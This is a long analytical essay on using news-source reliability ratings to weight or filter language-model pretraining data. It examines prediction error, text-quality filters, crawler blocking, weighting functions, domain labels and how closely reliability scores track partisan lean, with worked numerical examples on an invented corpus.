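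An average error of 0.107 is acceptable if the scores only slightly adjust how often each site is sampled, but it is risky if they are used to enforce a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.60, a site with a predicted score of 0.65 could easily belong below it. The worst error in the test was 0.515. Errors are probably larger on unrated sites, since raters tend to choose prominent outlets and the model must extrapolate from these to millions of obscure sites. Only half of the rated domains had text in all three months.

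Kondrup and colleagues also trained a model that classifies sites as credible or not credible with 85 percent accuracy. It is unsuitable for rating news because 98 percent of its labels come from collections of legitimate sites and phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords.

Predicted scores inherit any political lean in the scores they learned from. Suppose a site's rating is $y = q + b$, where $q$ is its true reliability and $b$ is the rater's bias for or against its politics. A model that sees only the site's features $x$, and learns by minimising squared error, will approach

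$$\hat{y}(x) = \mathrm{E}[q \mid x] + \mathrm{E}[b \mid x]$$

Here $\mathrm{E}[\,\cdot \mid x]$ means the average over sites with those features. A site's text and links usually reveal its politics, so the model can learn the bias and apply it to sites that no rater has seen. The error on test sites won't reveal this bias, because their ratings contain it too. The model will also learn the combined expert score's built-in preference for centrism.

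Even with fair ratings, the model may underrate a careful conservative local paper because it shares vocabulary and links with careless ones, whereas a human rater would have read the paper. This can happen if right-leaning sites in the training data are less reliable on average.

Kondrup and colleagues report no test for political lean. One could easily run a partial test by subtracting actual from predicted scores for the held-out sites and comparing the averages for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. A difference would reveal lean added by the model, but the test would not detect lean already in the raters' scores.

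### Why a text-quality classifier is no substitute

Most developers already run a quality classifier over every page, rated or not. The best-known evidence against using its scores in place of missing ratings is now rather old. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, a simple classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText from random web pages. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones.

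The two sets of quality scores were almost indistinguishable. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value of 0.085, so the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The distributions may still differ, but if the test used all the articles, this p-value corresponds to a largest gap of only about 2 percentage points, far too small to be useful for sorting news.

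When the team applied the filter to 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers, scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. The individual effects were modest. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a score about 1 percentage point higher. Papers from Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher before any adjustment for other factors. A text filter can therefore shift the political mix of a corpus without making it more accurate.

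Developers have replaced that filter, and nobody appears to have published the same factuality test on its successors. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) ran ten newer classifiers on 3 million pages and found that 43 to 62 percent of the variation in scores lay between sites rather than within them. These classifiers therefore favour some publishers over others, but they score text by how useful it looks for training. They also differ in which languages they score higher. DCLM gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while a Nemotron-CC classifier favoured English.

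Style still affects at least one current filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier reversed its decision on about 7 percent of them. Anyone with a rating file can repeat the 2022 test by scoring articles from high- and low-rated outlets with their own filter, which seems sensible before relying on it.

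### Agency copy on low-rated sites

A domain's rating can be badly wrong for articles the site did not write. News agencies such as the Associated Press sell stories to other publishers, and some sites copy them without permission. In *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018), 67 of 92 news sources had copied at least one article from another source or had one of their own copied, and some credible articles reappeared on unreliable sites. *Sampling the News Producers* (2018) suggests that fake and conspiracy sites may run real reports to look more credible. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019), which analysed 713,000 articles from 194 sources, also found some sites that mixed mainstream and conspiracy news.

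Copying can do the most harm when a curator removes duplicates before applying ratings. Suppose 40 sites carry the same agency report and the software keeps one copy more or less at random. If that copy is from a site below the rating floor, the report disappears from the corpus, even though Reuters or the BBC may have published it too. The curator can prevent this by recording every address where the text appeared and using the highest-rated one. The curator should also keep that site's version of the text, because alternative outlets that copy an article often change the substance of its headline.

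Copying between sites can also help with unrated ones. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) used content-sharing patterns to predict whether an unknown source was reliable, working with 184,736 articles from only 52 sources. All of these sources were clearly reliable or clearly unreliable, so the method had no mediocre ones to learn from.

### Reliable publishers that block crawlers

Ratings can only affect text that is in the crawl, and many reliable publishers have been opting out. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl and the main AI companies generally comply, according to research that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite.

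*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. For Common Crawl's crawler, the figures were 48.3 and 3.1 percent in May 2025, up from 4.8 and 1.0 percent in September 2023, so nearly all of the gap opened in under two years.

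The real difference in access may be smaller. Some sites block crawlers at the server instead of asking them to stay away. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by sending requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group appeared to block them. Their reputable group also excluded every outlet that Media Bias/Fact Check places beyond centre-left or centre-right, so the comparison partly reflects how centrist the outlets are.

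Evidence on political lean depends on how researchers measure lean. The table shows the share of sites in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data that block OpenAI's GPTBot.

| Measure of lean | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check's labels, news outlets only | 19.6% | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Party registration of Twitter users who shared the site, all kinds of sites | 7.3% | 18.5% | 7.0% |

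Both measures show that centrist sites block far more often. Only the first shows a gap between left and right. Reliability could explain at least part of that gap, since 55.4 percent of outlets with high factual ratings block GPTBot, compared with 3.7 percent of those with low ratings. The paper does not compare left and right outlets of equal reliability, so it can't separate the effect of reliability from that of partisan lean.

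The share of FineWeb's tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 percent in 2020 to 0.26 percent in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not establish that blocking caused the fall. They also report that the share from hyperpartisan sites grew, by 12 percent in one passage and by 44 to 55 percent in another that uses different periods, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

When publishers block crawlers, some of the best-rated outlets in the ratings file will have no text to weight. Raising the weights of the remaining reliable outlets only repeats their articles more often. Older crawls still contain many of the missing publishers, and more than 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens from before 2024 come from sites that now block Common Crawl, but using that text goes against those publishers' current requests. A licence is a cleaner solution for a company that can afford one. The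 Wall Street Journal, The Times and Le Monde, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others. The coverage report should list the highly rated outlets that are absent from the corpus, because neither coverage formula counts them.

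## Turning scores into weights or an allowlist

Scores rank the sources, but the curator still has to decide how much more a source with 90 points should count than one with 40. That choice determines how reliable the selected text looks by those scores, how much variety it keeps and how far its partisan lean shifts.

### Three weight functions

As before, source $i$ with $n_i$ tokens and weight $w_i$ makes up a share $p_i = w_i n_i / \sum_j w_j n_j$ of the training text. A weight function turns the source's score $s_i$ into $w_i$. These three cover most of what a curator is likely to want:

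- **Floor:** $w_i = 1$ if $s_i$ is at least some minimum $c$, and 0 otherwise. This is an allowlist.
- **Proportional:** $w_i = s_i$. A source with 90 points gets 2.25 times the weight of one with 40.
- **Power:** $w_i = s_i^k$ with $k$ above 1. If $k = 3$, the source with 90 points gets 11.4 times the weight.

Developers already use both step functions and rising curves with text-quality scores. *Olmo 3* replaced a step function, which keeps everything above a cutoff once, with a curve that repeats the best text more often. In the paper's illustration, the curve drops the bottom 40 percent of the text and includes the top 5 percent seven times. For selecting 250 billion tokens from a pool of one trillion, this kind of curve gave better results than taking the top quarter.

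*K2-V2* (2025), which documents another open model, weights documents in steps according to how many copies of them exist on the web. Its developers treated more copies as a sign of quality. Documents with two to five copies got a weight of 3, and those with more than 1,000 got a weight of 10. The developers chose these steps by rule of thumb after small experiments. Using copy counts this way looks risky for news, since both agency reports and popular hoaxes spread by copying.

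Proportional and power weights depend on the rater's scale as well as its ranking of outlets. When the scores in Lin and colleagues' comparison are cubed, Breitbart's weight is 25 percent of the New York Times's using Ad Fontes Media's ratings and 0.6 percent using the fact-checkers' ratings. Both raters rank the Times above Breitbart, so a curator who compared only the rankings would miss the difference.

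News weights also need rescaling before they are combined with the rest of the corpus. If software manuals have a weight of 1 and newspapers have weights between 40 and 90, news will dominate the training data. Dividing each news weight by the average weight of a news token keeps the total amount of news the same and changes only the mix of sources within it.

### One corpus under different weights

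An invented news corpus illustrates what the functions do. It has 100 million tokens, half from left-leaning sources and half from right-leaning ones, and each source scores 90, 70 or 40. The left-leaning text averages 78.4 and the right-leaning text 60.4, a gap of 18 points.

The table multiplies the tokens in each group by their weight. It divides scores by 100 first to keep the numbers small, which does not change the shares.

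| Group | Tokens (millions) | Proportional | Floor of 60 | Cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, score 90 | 30 | 27.0 | 30 | 21.9 |
| Left, score 70 | 14 | 9.8 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Left, score 40 | 6 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Right, score 90 | 12 | 10.8 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Right, score 70 | 14 | 9.8 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Right, score 40 | 24 | 9.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Left total | 50 | 39.2 | 44 | 27.1 |
| Overall total | 100 | 69.4 | 70 | 42.1 |

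The left share is the left total divided by the overall total. For proportional weights it is 39.2 / 69.4, or 56.5 percent. The next table adds squared scores and a stricter floor. It also gives the effective sample size, which measures how much variety remains after weighting.

| Rule | Mean score | Left share | Effective sample (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 69.4 | 50.0% | 100 |
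| Proportional | 75.7 | 56.5% | 92 |
| Squared | 80.2 | 61.1% | 79 |
| Floor of 60 | 82.0 | 62.9% | 70 |
| Cubed | 83.2 | 64.2% | 69 |
| Floor of 80 | 90.0 | 71.4% | 42 |

The text moves further left as the curator weights more heavily by score. In every row, the left share rises by about one percentage point for each point gained in mean score. Cubing the scores, for example, raises the mean by 13.8 points and the left share by 14.2 percentage points.

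The trade-off between average score and left-leaning share is so steady because of how the corpus is made up. Left-leaning sources supply 20 percent of the text that scores 40, 50 percent of the text that scores 70 and 71 percent of the text that scores 90, so their share rises by about one percentage point for each point of score. Any rule based only on scores will therefore add about one percentage point to the left-leaning share for each point it adds to the average score, whatever the shape of its weighting curve.

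In a real corpus, the left-leaning share of text may not change linearly with the reliability score. If left- and right-leaning text were equally common at every score above 70, and right-leaning text were more common below it, a cutoff of 70 would shift the balance toward the left, but a higher cutoff would shift it no further. A curator can check for this by plotting the left-leaning share of tokens in each score band before choosing a weighting function.

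The shift is the same size whatever caused the score gap, but if rater bias caused some of the gap, part of the rise in the mean score doesn't reflect higher reliability. Correcting for lean can restore the balance, but it also has drawbacks.

### Effective sample size and repeated text

Weighting concentrates training on fewer sources. Survey statisticians measure a similar loss with the effective sample size, which for a corpus is

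$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 n_i}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of tokens when all weights are equal and falls as the weights spread out. With cubed scores it is about 69 million, almost the same as the 70 million tokens that remain after applying a minimum score of 60. Cubing keeps the low-scoring text in the corpus, but training draws so little of it that the corpus loses about as much variety as if the curator had deleted 30 percent of the text.

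The formula is only a rough guide, because it treats tokens as independent and two articles from the same newsroom are not. It is also silent about repetition. If training draws $T$ tokens from the corpus in total, the average number of passes over source $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{T\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j n_j}$$

Suppose training draws 400 million tokens from the invented corpus. Without weighting, all the text appears four times. With cubed scores, text that scores 90 appears almost seven times and text that scores 70 about three times, while a passage that scores 40 has roughly a 60 percent chance of appearing once.

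Four passes is a common rule of thumb for training on a single source. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) suggests that a scarce source can be repeated more times when it is part of a larger mixture, as news usually is. The best number of repeats in its experiments rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. The *Olmo 3* team was more cautious and set a maximum of seven after its own tests.

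The same mixture study found that using the top 5, 10 or 20 percent of its scarce data, ranked by quality, consistently gave better results than repeating the top 1 percent, which held just 26 million tokens. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), however, found that DCLM, a strictly filtered web corpus, beat the less filtered RefinedWeb on a broad multiple-choice exam even when training repeated DCLM's text. The results are compatible if the better corpus is large enough to need few repeats. Both studies concern text quality rather than source reliability, but they are a reason to be wary of a very high reliability floor.

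### How weighting goes wrong

**A few large outlets can dominate.** Web text is already concentrated. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top 0.2 percent of web addresses supply 41.6 percent of the text in DCLM. Weighting by score increases that concentration if the large outlets also score well. Suppose one newspaper supplies all 12 million right-leaning tokens that score 90 in the invented corpus. Weighting by cubed scores raises its share of the right-leaning text from 24 percent to 58 percent, and a floor of 80 leaves it as the only right-leaning source.

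The left share does not reveal this problem, so the curator should also calculate the effective number of outlets, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, separately for left and right. Ten outlets of equal size give 10. If one grows to half the text and the other nine split the rest equally, the result is 3.6. The usual remedy is to cap each outlet's share.

**A small score change can shift the mix sharply if it crosses the floor.** Suppose another newspaper supplies all 14 million right-leaning tokens that score 70, and a new edition of the ratings lowers its score to 59. With a floor of 60, the left share rises from 62.9 to 78.6 percent, while with proportional weights it rises only from 56.5 to 57.8 percent.

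To look for such cliffs, the curator can rebuild the selection with the floor a few points higher and lower and compare the results. If the left share or the number of tokens changes sharply, one or two big outlets probably have scores near the floor. A ramp makes the drop more gradual. For example, the weight could rise steadily from 0 at 50 points to 1 at 70, which would give the downgraded newspaper a weight of 0.45.

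**The model overfits to repeated text.** It learns the particular articles so closely that it gets worse at predicting new ones. Its training loss (the model's average prediction error) keeps falling while its loss on unseen articles starts to rise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) produced this by training models with 300 million parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Larger models also overfit, and even with tuned settings, one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

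*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) models overfitting as a separate penalty that grows with repetition and is worse for small datasets and large models. Strong weight decay, a training setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero, cut this penalty by about 70 percent. A curator who can't change that setting has to limit repetition instead.

A safe number of repeats for one kind of text may not suit another. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, and recommends trying several repeat counts on a small model with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters as the large model. It did not cover news, so a curator would have to run that test on news articles. The curator should evaluate the small model on unseen articles from the outlets with the most repeats, because an average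 over the whole corpus can hide a problem in a small part of it.

### Keeping the text and marking its source

A curator can also keep the mix unchanged and put a label, such as the domain name, at the start of each document, in the hope that the model will learn which sources to rely on. This discards no text and takes almost no extra work, because a crawl already records the addresses.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) tested the idea on invented biographies, which made it possible to measure exactly how much a model had learned. One eighth of the training tokens described a limited set of people, each of whom appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths were "junk", drawn from biographies of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared. The junk cut the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. When the researchers put one special token at the start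 of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of 2. With the token and 300 appearances per person, the model learned as much as it had from 100 appearances without junk.

The result is impressive, but the junk was not false. It consisted of facts too rare to be worth memorising. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm, and a popular hoax is also repetitive. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use a label to find text it can learn from, but not that it can use one to find text that is true.

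Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web text. For the first 90 percent of training, each document began with its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10 percent used plain documents so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. A model trained without labels scored 55.7 percent on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. A model trained only on labelled text, with no plain final stage, scored 50.3 percent when tested without labels. Each figure comes from a single training run.

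When the team replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7, so the benefit came from grouping documents by source and not from anything the model had already learned about the names. Broader labels helped less, and using only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that web addresses and finely graded quality scores sped up training, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. A curator should therefore probably label text with its domain instead of marking it as reliable or unreliable.

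At least one released model was trained with this kind of label. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) puts the content type, language, subject area and source in front of each training example.

The closest test on news used labels for location. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on English-language news with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers differ between countries and counted how often a model's preference moved the right way when the stated country changed. When the prompt gave both models the country, training with these labels raised this rate from 6.0 to 7.8 percent at 1 billion parameters and from 21.4 to 24.1 percent at 3 billion. The gain is real but small, and most of the larger model's ability came from seeing the country in the prompt.

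Evidence that models can learn which sources to *trust* comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model read statements that gave famous people made-up aliases, for example that "xyz" is Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about each alias. Every statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with the reliable string agreed with the answers, so xyz turned out to be a queen. Statements with the unreliable string contradicted them.
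2. The model read statements about new aliases, again with both strings but with no questions or answers to check them against.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on statements that carried the reliable string. The strings had no meaning of their own, so it must have learned the difference from the first stage. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs. It was stronger in larger models and nearly vanished when the model processed almost all the data in one batch.

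The effect also depended on how well the string predicted the truth, and it disappeared when the string was right only half the time. When it was right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable string more than true ones with the unreliable string. A model might likewise absorb a good newspaper's occasional errors because the newspaper is usually right. On direct questions about who an alias was, the model did better with statements that had a completely new string than with those that had the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. All their data was artificial.

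Such a model may learn to favor sources that agree with the majority rather than sources that are accurate. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave a model conflicting biographies attributed to two groups of invented newspapers. Other, unattributed texts supported one group or the other. When the support was equal, the model showed almost no preference. As the support became more lopsided, the model increasingly preferred the group with more of it, even for people about whom each group had only one statement. If this carries over to real news, labels will not correct for a politically lopsided corpus, because the model could come to trust outlets for agreeing with most of the text, whether or not they are right.

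Labels are also weak protection against falsehoods. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on false documents that carried a clear warning. The models could identify the documents as false when asked, but training on them still shifted the models' beliefs towards the false claims. The warnings helped mainly with the most outlandish claims. Current models also don't seem to have learned much about judging sources from ordinary training. In 670,000 trials with 13 models, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a source's popularity changed the models' answers more than its reliability did, and both effects were small. A curator who is confident that a site publishes hoaxes should leave it out instead of labelling it.

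Labelling keeps the left-leaning share of the invented corpus at 50 percent and its mean score at 69.4, but the political shift could still return when people use the model. Gao and colleagues could steer their model by putting a label in the prompt. On one set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9 percent when the label was the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent when it was that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A developer might put a top-rated newspaper's domain in every prompt to get more careful answers. The model would then draw on everything it had learned about that newspaper, probably including its politics, and 71 percent of the top-scoring text in the invented corpus leans left.

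## Measuring how closely reliability scores track partisan lean

How much a set of weights shifts the partisan lean of a corpus depends on how closely reliability scores track lean in that corpus. To measure this, the curator needs both a score and a lean label for each source, but lean is hard to measure. Published figures for the partisan gap in scores range from under 10 points to 34, largely because researchers have averaged over different things.

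### Where lean labels come from

The most common labels are editors' judgements, such as Media Bias/Fact Check's seven-step scale. Its reports usually include a picture with a marker on a left-right line. The University of North Carolina's *Methods and Data* describes converting 67 versions of that picture into numbers from −33 to +33 to get a finer scale. These numbers make it easy to calculate a correlation, but their accuracy depends on the editor's judgement of where the centre lies.

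AllSides, a company that rates outlets' lean, tries to avoid this with blind surveys, in which people rate content without knowing who published it. In December 2025, 420 people gave MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) an average rating of −5.08, or "Left" (AllSides, 2025). Democrats, independents and Republicans all placed it on the left. The company also collects votes from visitors to its site but does not adjust them for who votes. AllSides warns that if only liberals rate an outlet, they may call it centrist when Americans on average would call it left-leaning.

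An outlet's partisan lean can also be measured from its audience. The Pew Research Center's *Coverage from news outlets with a right-leaning audience cited fewer source types* groups outlets this way, and *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), a collection of news articles for research, includes Pew's data on how much five groups, from liberal to conservative, trust each outlet. But a newspaper that conservatives stop trusting will look more left-leaning even if its articles stay the same. Choosing between editors' labels and audience data can also change a result completely, as it did in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data on crawler blocking.

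Classifiers can estimate lean from the text itself. But they are often trained on articles labelled with their publisher's lean, so they may learn to recognise the publisher's style or usual subjects instead of its politics.

A quicker method is to ask a language model about the outlet. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, had GPT-4o rate each domain from −5 (strongly favours Democrats or liberals) to 5 (strongly favours Republicans or conservatives). They checked the results against other widely used measures of lean. However, they gave the model only the domain name and instructed it to guess when unsure, so an obscure site's score looks as reliable as the New York Times's even if it is a guess. The scores may also partly reflect a site's reputation for accuracy, not just its politics.

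All these methods usually assign each outlet a single label, but an outlet's articles don't all share its lean. A conservative paper's football reports, for example, are not conservative text in any useful sense. Labeling by outlet can therefore badly distort a count of tokens by lean. Suppose a left-leaning newspaper has 60 million tokens, 20 percent of them about politics, and a right-leaning opinion site has 40 million, 80 percent of them about politics. By outlet label, 60 percent of the text is left-leaning, but only 12 million of the 44 million political tokens come from the left-leaning newspaper.

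Wrong labels also affect the measured score gap. If a share $e$ of the sources in each group belongs in the other, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the scores, then

$$G_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2e)\,G_{\text{true}}$$

If 10 percent of the labels on each side are wrong, and the mistakes don't depend on a site's quality, a true gap of 30 points is measured as 24. Mistakes that depend on quality can make the measured gap too large or too small. For example, an editor who assumes that a shoddy site must be right-wing will make the gap look larger than it is.

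### Published gaps

The broadest comparison uses NewsGuard's own labels, which mark some sources as left- or right-leaning. According to an online summary of the audit by Lühring and colleagues, left-leaning sources average 60.6 points and right-leaning ones 26.4. The labels matched manual coding and Media Bias/Fact Check 83 percent of the time, but only 33.4 percent of sources have a label. Lühring and colleagues add that most of the labelled sources are American, but the Complexity Science Hub reports that left-leaning sources also score nearly twice as high as right-leaning ones in Germany and Austria.

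The whole database averaged 63.6 points in September 2024. If the other figures come from the same version, the two thirds of sources without a political label must average at least 65. Left-leaning sources would then score below unlabelled ones on average, and right-leaning sources much further below.

The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, used AllSides' classifications of outlets by lean to compare the average NewsGuard scores of "left" and "lean left" outlets with those of "right" and "lean right" ones. In the first study, the left group averaged 93 and the right group 66, according to *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today’s Perfect Score Unchanged* on NewsBusters, the Center's own site. When the study was repeated, Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, reported a gap of 25 points, and the Washington Examiner's *Media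 ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias* gives the averages as 91 and 66. The Center infers from the gap that NewsGuard is biased in favor of left-wing outlets, but the averages are in line with what academic researchers have found.

Other researchers have scored the links that people share. For *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022) collected 3.4 million tweets posted by members of the US Congress and the German and British parliaments between January 2016 and March 2022. They looked up each linked site in NewsGuard and grouped the links by the politician's party, regardless of the outlet's lean. *Friends as Sensors* instead grouped tweets by the lean of the outlet they linked to. It reports interquartile ranges, which cover the middle half of the tweets when sorted by score.

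| What each study scored | Source | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average source in NewsGuard's database | Lühring and colleagues | 60.6 | 26.4 |
| Average outlet on AllSides's list, first study | NewsBusters | 93 | 66 |
| Average outlet on AllSides's list, repeat | Washington Examiner | 91 | 66 |
| Average link from Congress, 2016–2018 | Lasser and colleagues | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| Average link from Congress, 2020–2022 | Lasser and colleagues | 94.8 | 85.2 |
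| Middle half of tweets, random users | *Friends as Sensors* | 80–100 | 30–69.5 |
| Middle half of tweets, accounts those users retweet | *Friends as Sensors* | 87.5–100 | 20–69.5 |

The upper limit for right-leaning tweets is 69.5 in both samples. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* reports the same score for Fox News, so the limit may well come from that one heavily shared outlet.

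The gap in Congress more than doubled between the two periods, from 4.3 points to 9.6. Lasser and colleagues used one version of the ratings throughout, so the change came from Republicans linking to different sites. In a corpus that spans many years, the gap could likewise differ between older and newer pages.

Lasser and colleagues also counted links to sites scoring below 60. Republicans linked to such sites 9.1 times as often as Democrats (3.86 percent of links against 0.43). In Germany, the centre-right CDU/CSU linked to them 6.3 times as often as the centre-left SPD, a fairly similar ratio but a much smaller difference, because the shares were 0.18 and 0.03 percent. The far-right AfD's share was much higher, at 6.4 percent in 2020–2022. In Britain, the shares were 0.25 percent for the Conservatives and 0.05 percent for Labour.

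These shares depend on the list of sites. With a second list, compiled independently of NewsGuard, the Republican share for 2020–2022 was 11.3 percent instead of 5.5 percent. The share also varied with the version of NewsGuard's database in the audit by Lühring and colleagues, where it was 2 to 3 percent with some versions and 8 percent with others.

*Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) is the widest comparison across countries. It used every public tweet from 24 hours in September 2022 and inferred each user's side from the politicians that user retweeted. In all six countries with NewsGuard ratings (the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Italy), the right linked to lower-scoring outlets than the left. The German result is harder to interpret as a left-right difference, because the method separated supporters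 of the governing parties from supporters of populist ones and put many Left Party supporters on the same side as AfD supporters.

The strongest published correlation comes from Mosleh and colleagues, who analysed almost 11 million posts with news links on seven social media platforms. Using the combined expert score of Lin and colleagues, they found a correlation of −0.93 between conservative lean and quality. They calculated this from seven platform averages, so it means that platforms where people share more right-leaning news also have lower-quality news. Averaging hides the differences between outlets on the same platform, and a correlation across individual outlets would almost certainly be weaker. With seven data points, the 95 percent confidence interval is also wide, from about −0.99 to −0.59.

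### Why the gaps differ

Each of these averages has the same form. If source $i$ has score $s_i$ and counts $u_i$ times, the gap between the left-leaning sources $L$ and the right-leaning sources $R$ is

$$G_u = \frac{\sum_{i \in L} u_i s_i}{\sum_{i \in L} u_i} - \frac{\sum_{i \in R} u_i s_i}{\sum_{i \in R} u_i}$$

Setting every $u_i$ to 1 gives the gap between outlets. Using visits, shares or tokens for $u_i$ gives other gaps from the same ratings.

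Suppose the left has one newspaper that scores 95 and ten blogs that score 50, while the right has one newspaper that scores 85 and thirty blogs that score 20. The average score per outlet is 54 on the left and 22 on the right, a gap of 32 points. If each newspaper has 60 million tokens and each blog has 200,000, the averages weighted by tokens are 94 and 79, and the gap is 14 points.

Small, highly partisan sources probably explain part of the difference between the NewsGuard database and the AllSides list. Lühring, the audit's lead author, told the Complexity Science Hub that such sources tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard scores. The AllSides list consists largely of better-known outlets. The left's average is about 30 points higher on that list than in the full database, and the right's is about 40 points higher, so small sites pull down both averages,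 the right's somewhat more. The gap between left and right remains large among well-known outlets, at 25 to 27 points compared with 34 in the full database, though the two comparisons also differ in date and in who assigned the lean labels.

Predictions about a corpus depend on which averages are used. With proportional weights, a group's new share is its old share multiplied by its average score and divided by the average score of the whole corpus. If a corpus starts with equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text, the left share would rise to 70 percent using the averages for the full database, 58 percent using the averages of 91 and 66, and 53 percent using those for links from Congress in 2020–2022. None of these studies counted training tokens, so these predictions cannot replace a measurement on the actual corpus.

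How a collection was assembled matters as much as the unit. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) gives counts of search results by lean and NewsGuard score for four search engines. The researchers sent all four the same sets of queries about LGBTIQ+ topics and people, prepared for France, Germany and Britain. The percentages below are calculated from those counts and leave out results without a left or right label.

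| Search engine | Left-leaning results below 60 | Right-leaning results below 60 | Left share before a floor of 60 | Left share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 0.1% | 24.8% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| Google | 2.4% | 28.0% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| Yandex | 5.5% | 58.6% | 45.8% | 65.8% |
| Mojeek | 3.9% | 70.1% | 34.2% | 62.5% |

Applying the same floor and ratings raises the left share by 4 percentage points on Bing and 28 on Mojeek, a small British engine designed to favour less well-known sites. A general crawl also contains many obscure sites, so the effect there could be closer to Mojeek's, although large sites supply most of the crawl's text. NewsGuard had rated only 21 percent of Mojeek's results and 35 percent of Google's, and the queries covered one contentious subject.

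### Exceptions to the pattern

Fox News's 20-point lead over MS NOW is one exception to the pattern, and the conservative magazine National Review's lead over CNN is another. National Review has 92.5 points and CNN has 80 in NewsGuard scores that Truthdig takes from the Wall Street Journal. There is little doubt about the lean labels here, as Ad Fontes Media also puts CNN's and MSNBC's websites on the left, at −6.92 and −14.24, according to Mediaite's *Major Digital News Outlets Ranked*.

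If scores on each side follow a bell curve with the same spread, and left-leaning outlets average one standard deviation higher, a randomly chosen right-leaning outlet will still outscore a randomly chosen left-leaning one about 24 percent of the time.

Bluesky, a social network whose users lean left, looks like a more serious exception. *MurkySky* (Reddy and Ciampaglia, 2025) tracked news links there from June to August 2024. About 2 percent of rated links went to sources scoring below 60 points. Among English-language sources, outlets labelled "Left" or "Lean Left" made up 56 percent of this unreliable content, and those labelled "Right" or "Lean Right" made up 20 percent. The left-leaning Daily Kos and MSNBC were the two most-shared unreliable sites, ahead of the right-wing Gateway Pundit.

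Left-leaning outlets supplied most of the unreliable links because they supplied most links of any kind, including 84 percent of the reliable ones. For every 10,000 links, these figures imply that about 8,300 went to left-leaning outlets, of which 111 (1.3 percent) were unreliable. At most about 1,650 went to right-leaning outlets, of which 40 (at least 2.4 percent) were unreliable. The exact number of right-leaning links is unclear because the published shares for reliable sources add up to more than 100 percent. A minimum reliability score of 60 would still have raised the left-leaning share of links, but only by about half a percentage point.

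*A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, which covers January to early March 2024, found that users at both political extremes shared lower-scoring sources than other users did. A plot of score against lean would then look like an arch, and the correlation between the two can be close to zero even when they are strongly related. Weighting by score would shift weight from both extremes towards the middle, which a comparison of only left and right could miss.

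### What to calculate for a corpus

The curator can directly measure how closely reliability scores track partisan lean once each news source has a score, a token count and a lean label. The label should preferably come from a different organisation than the score.

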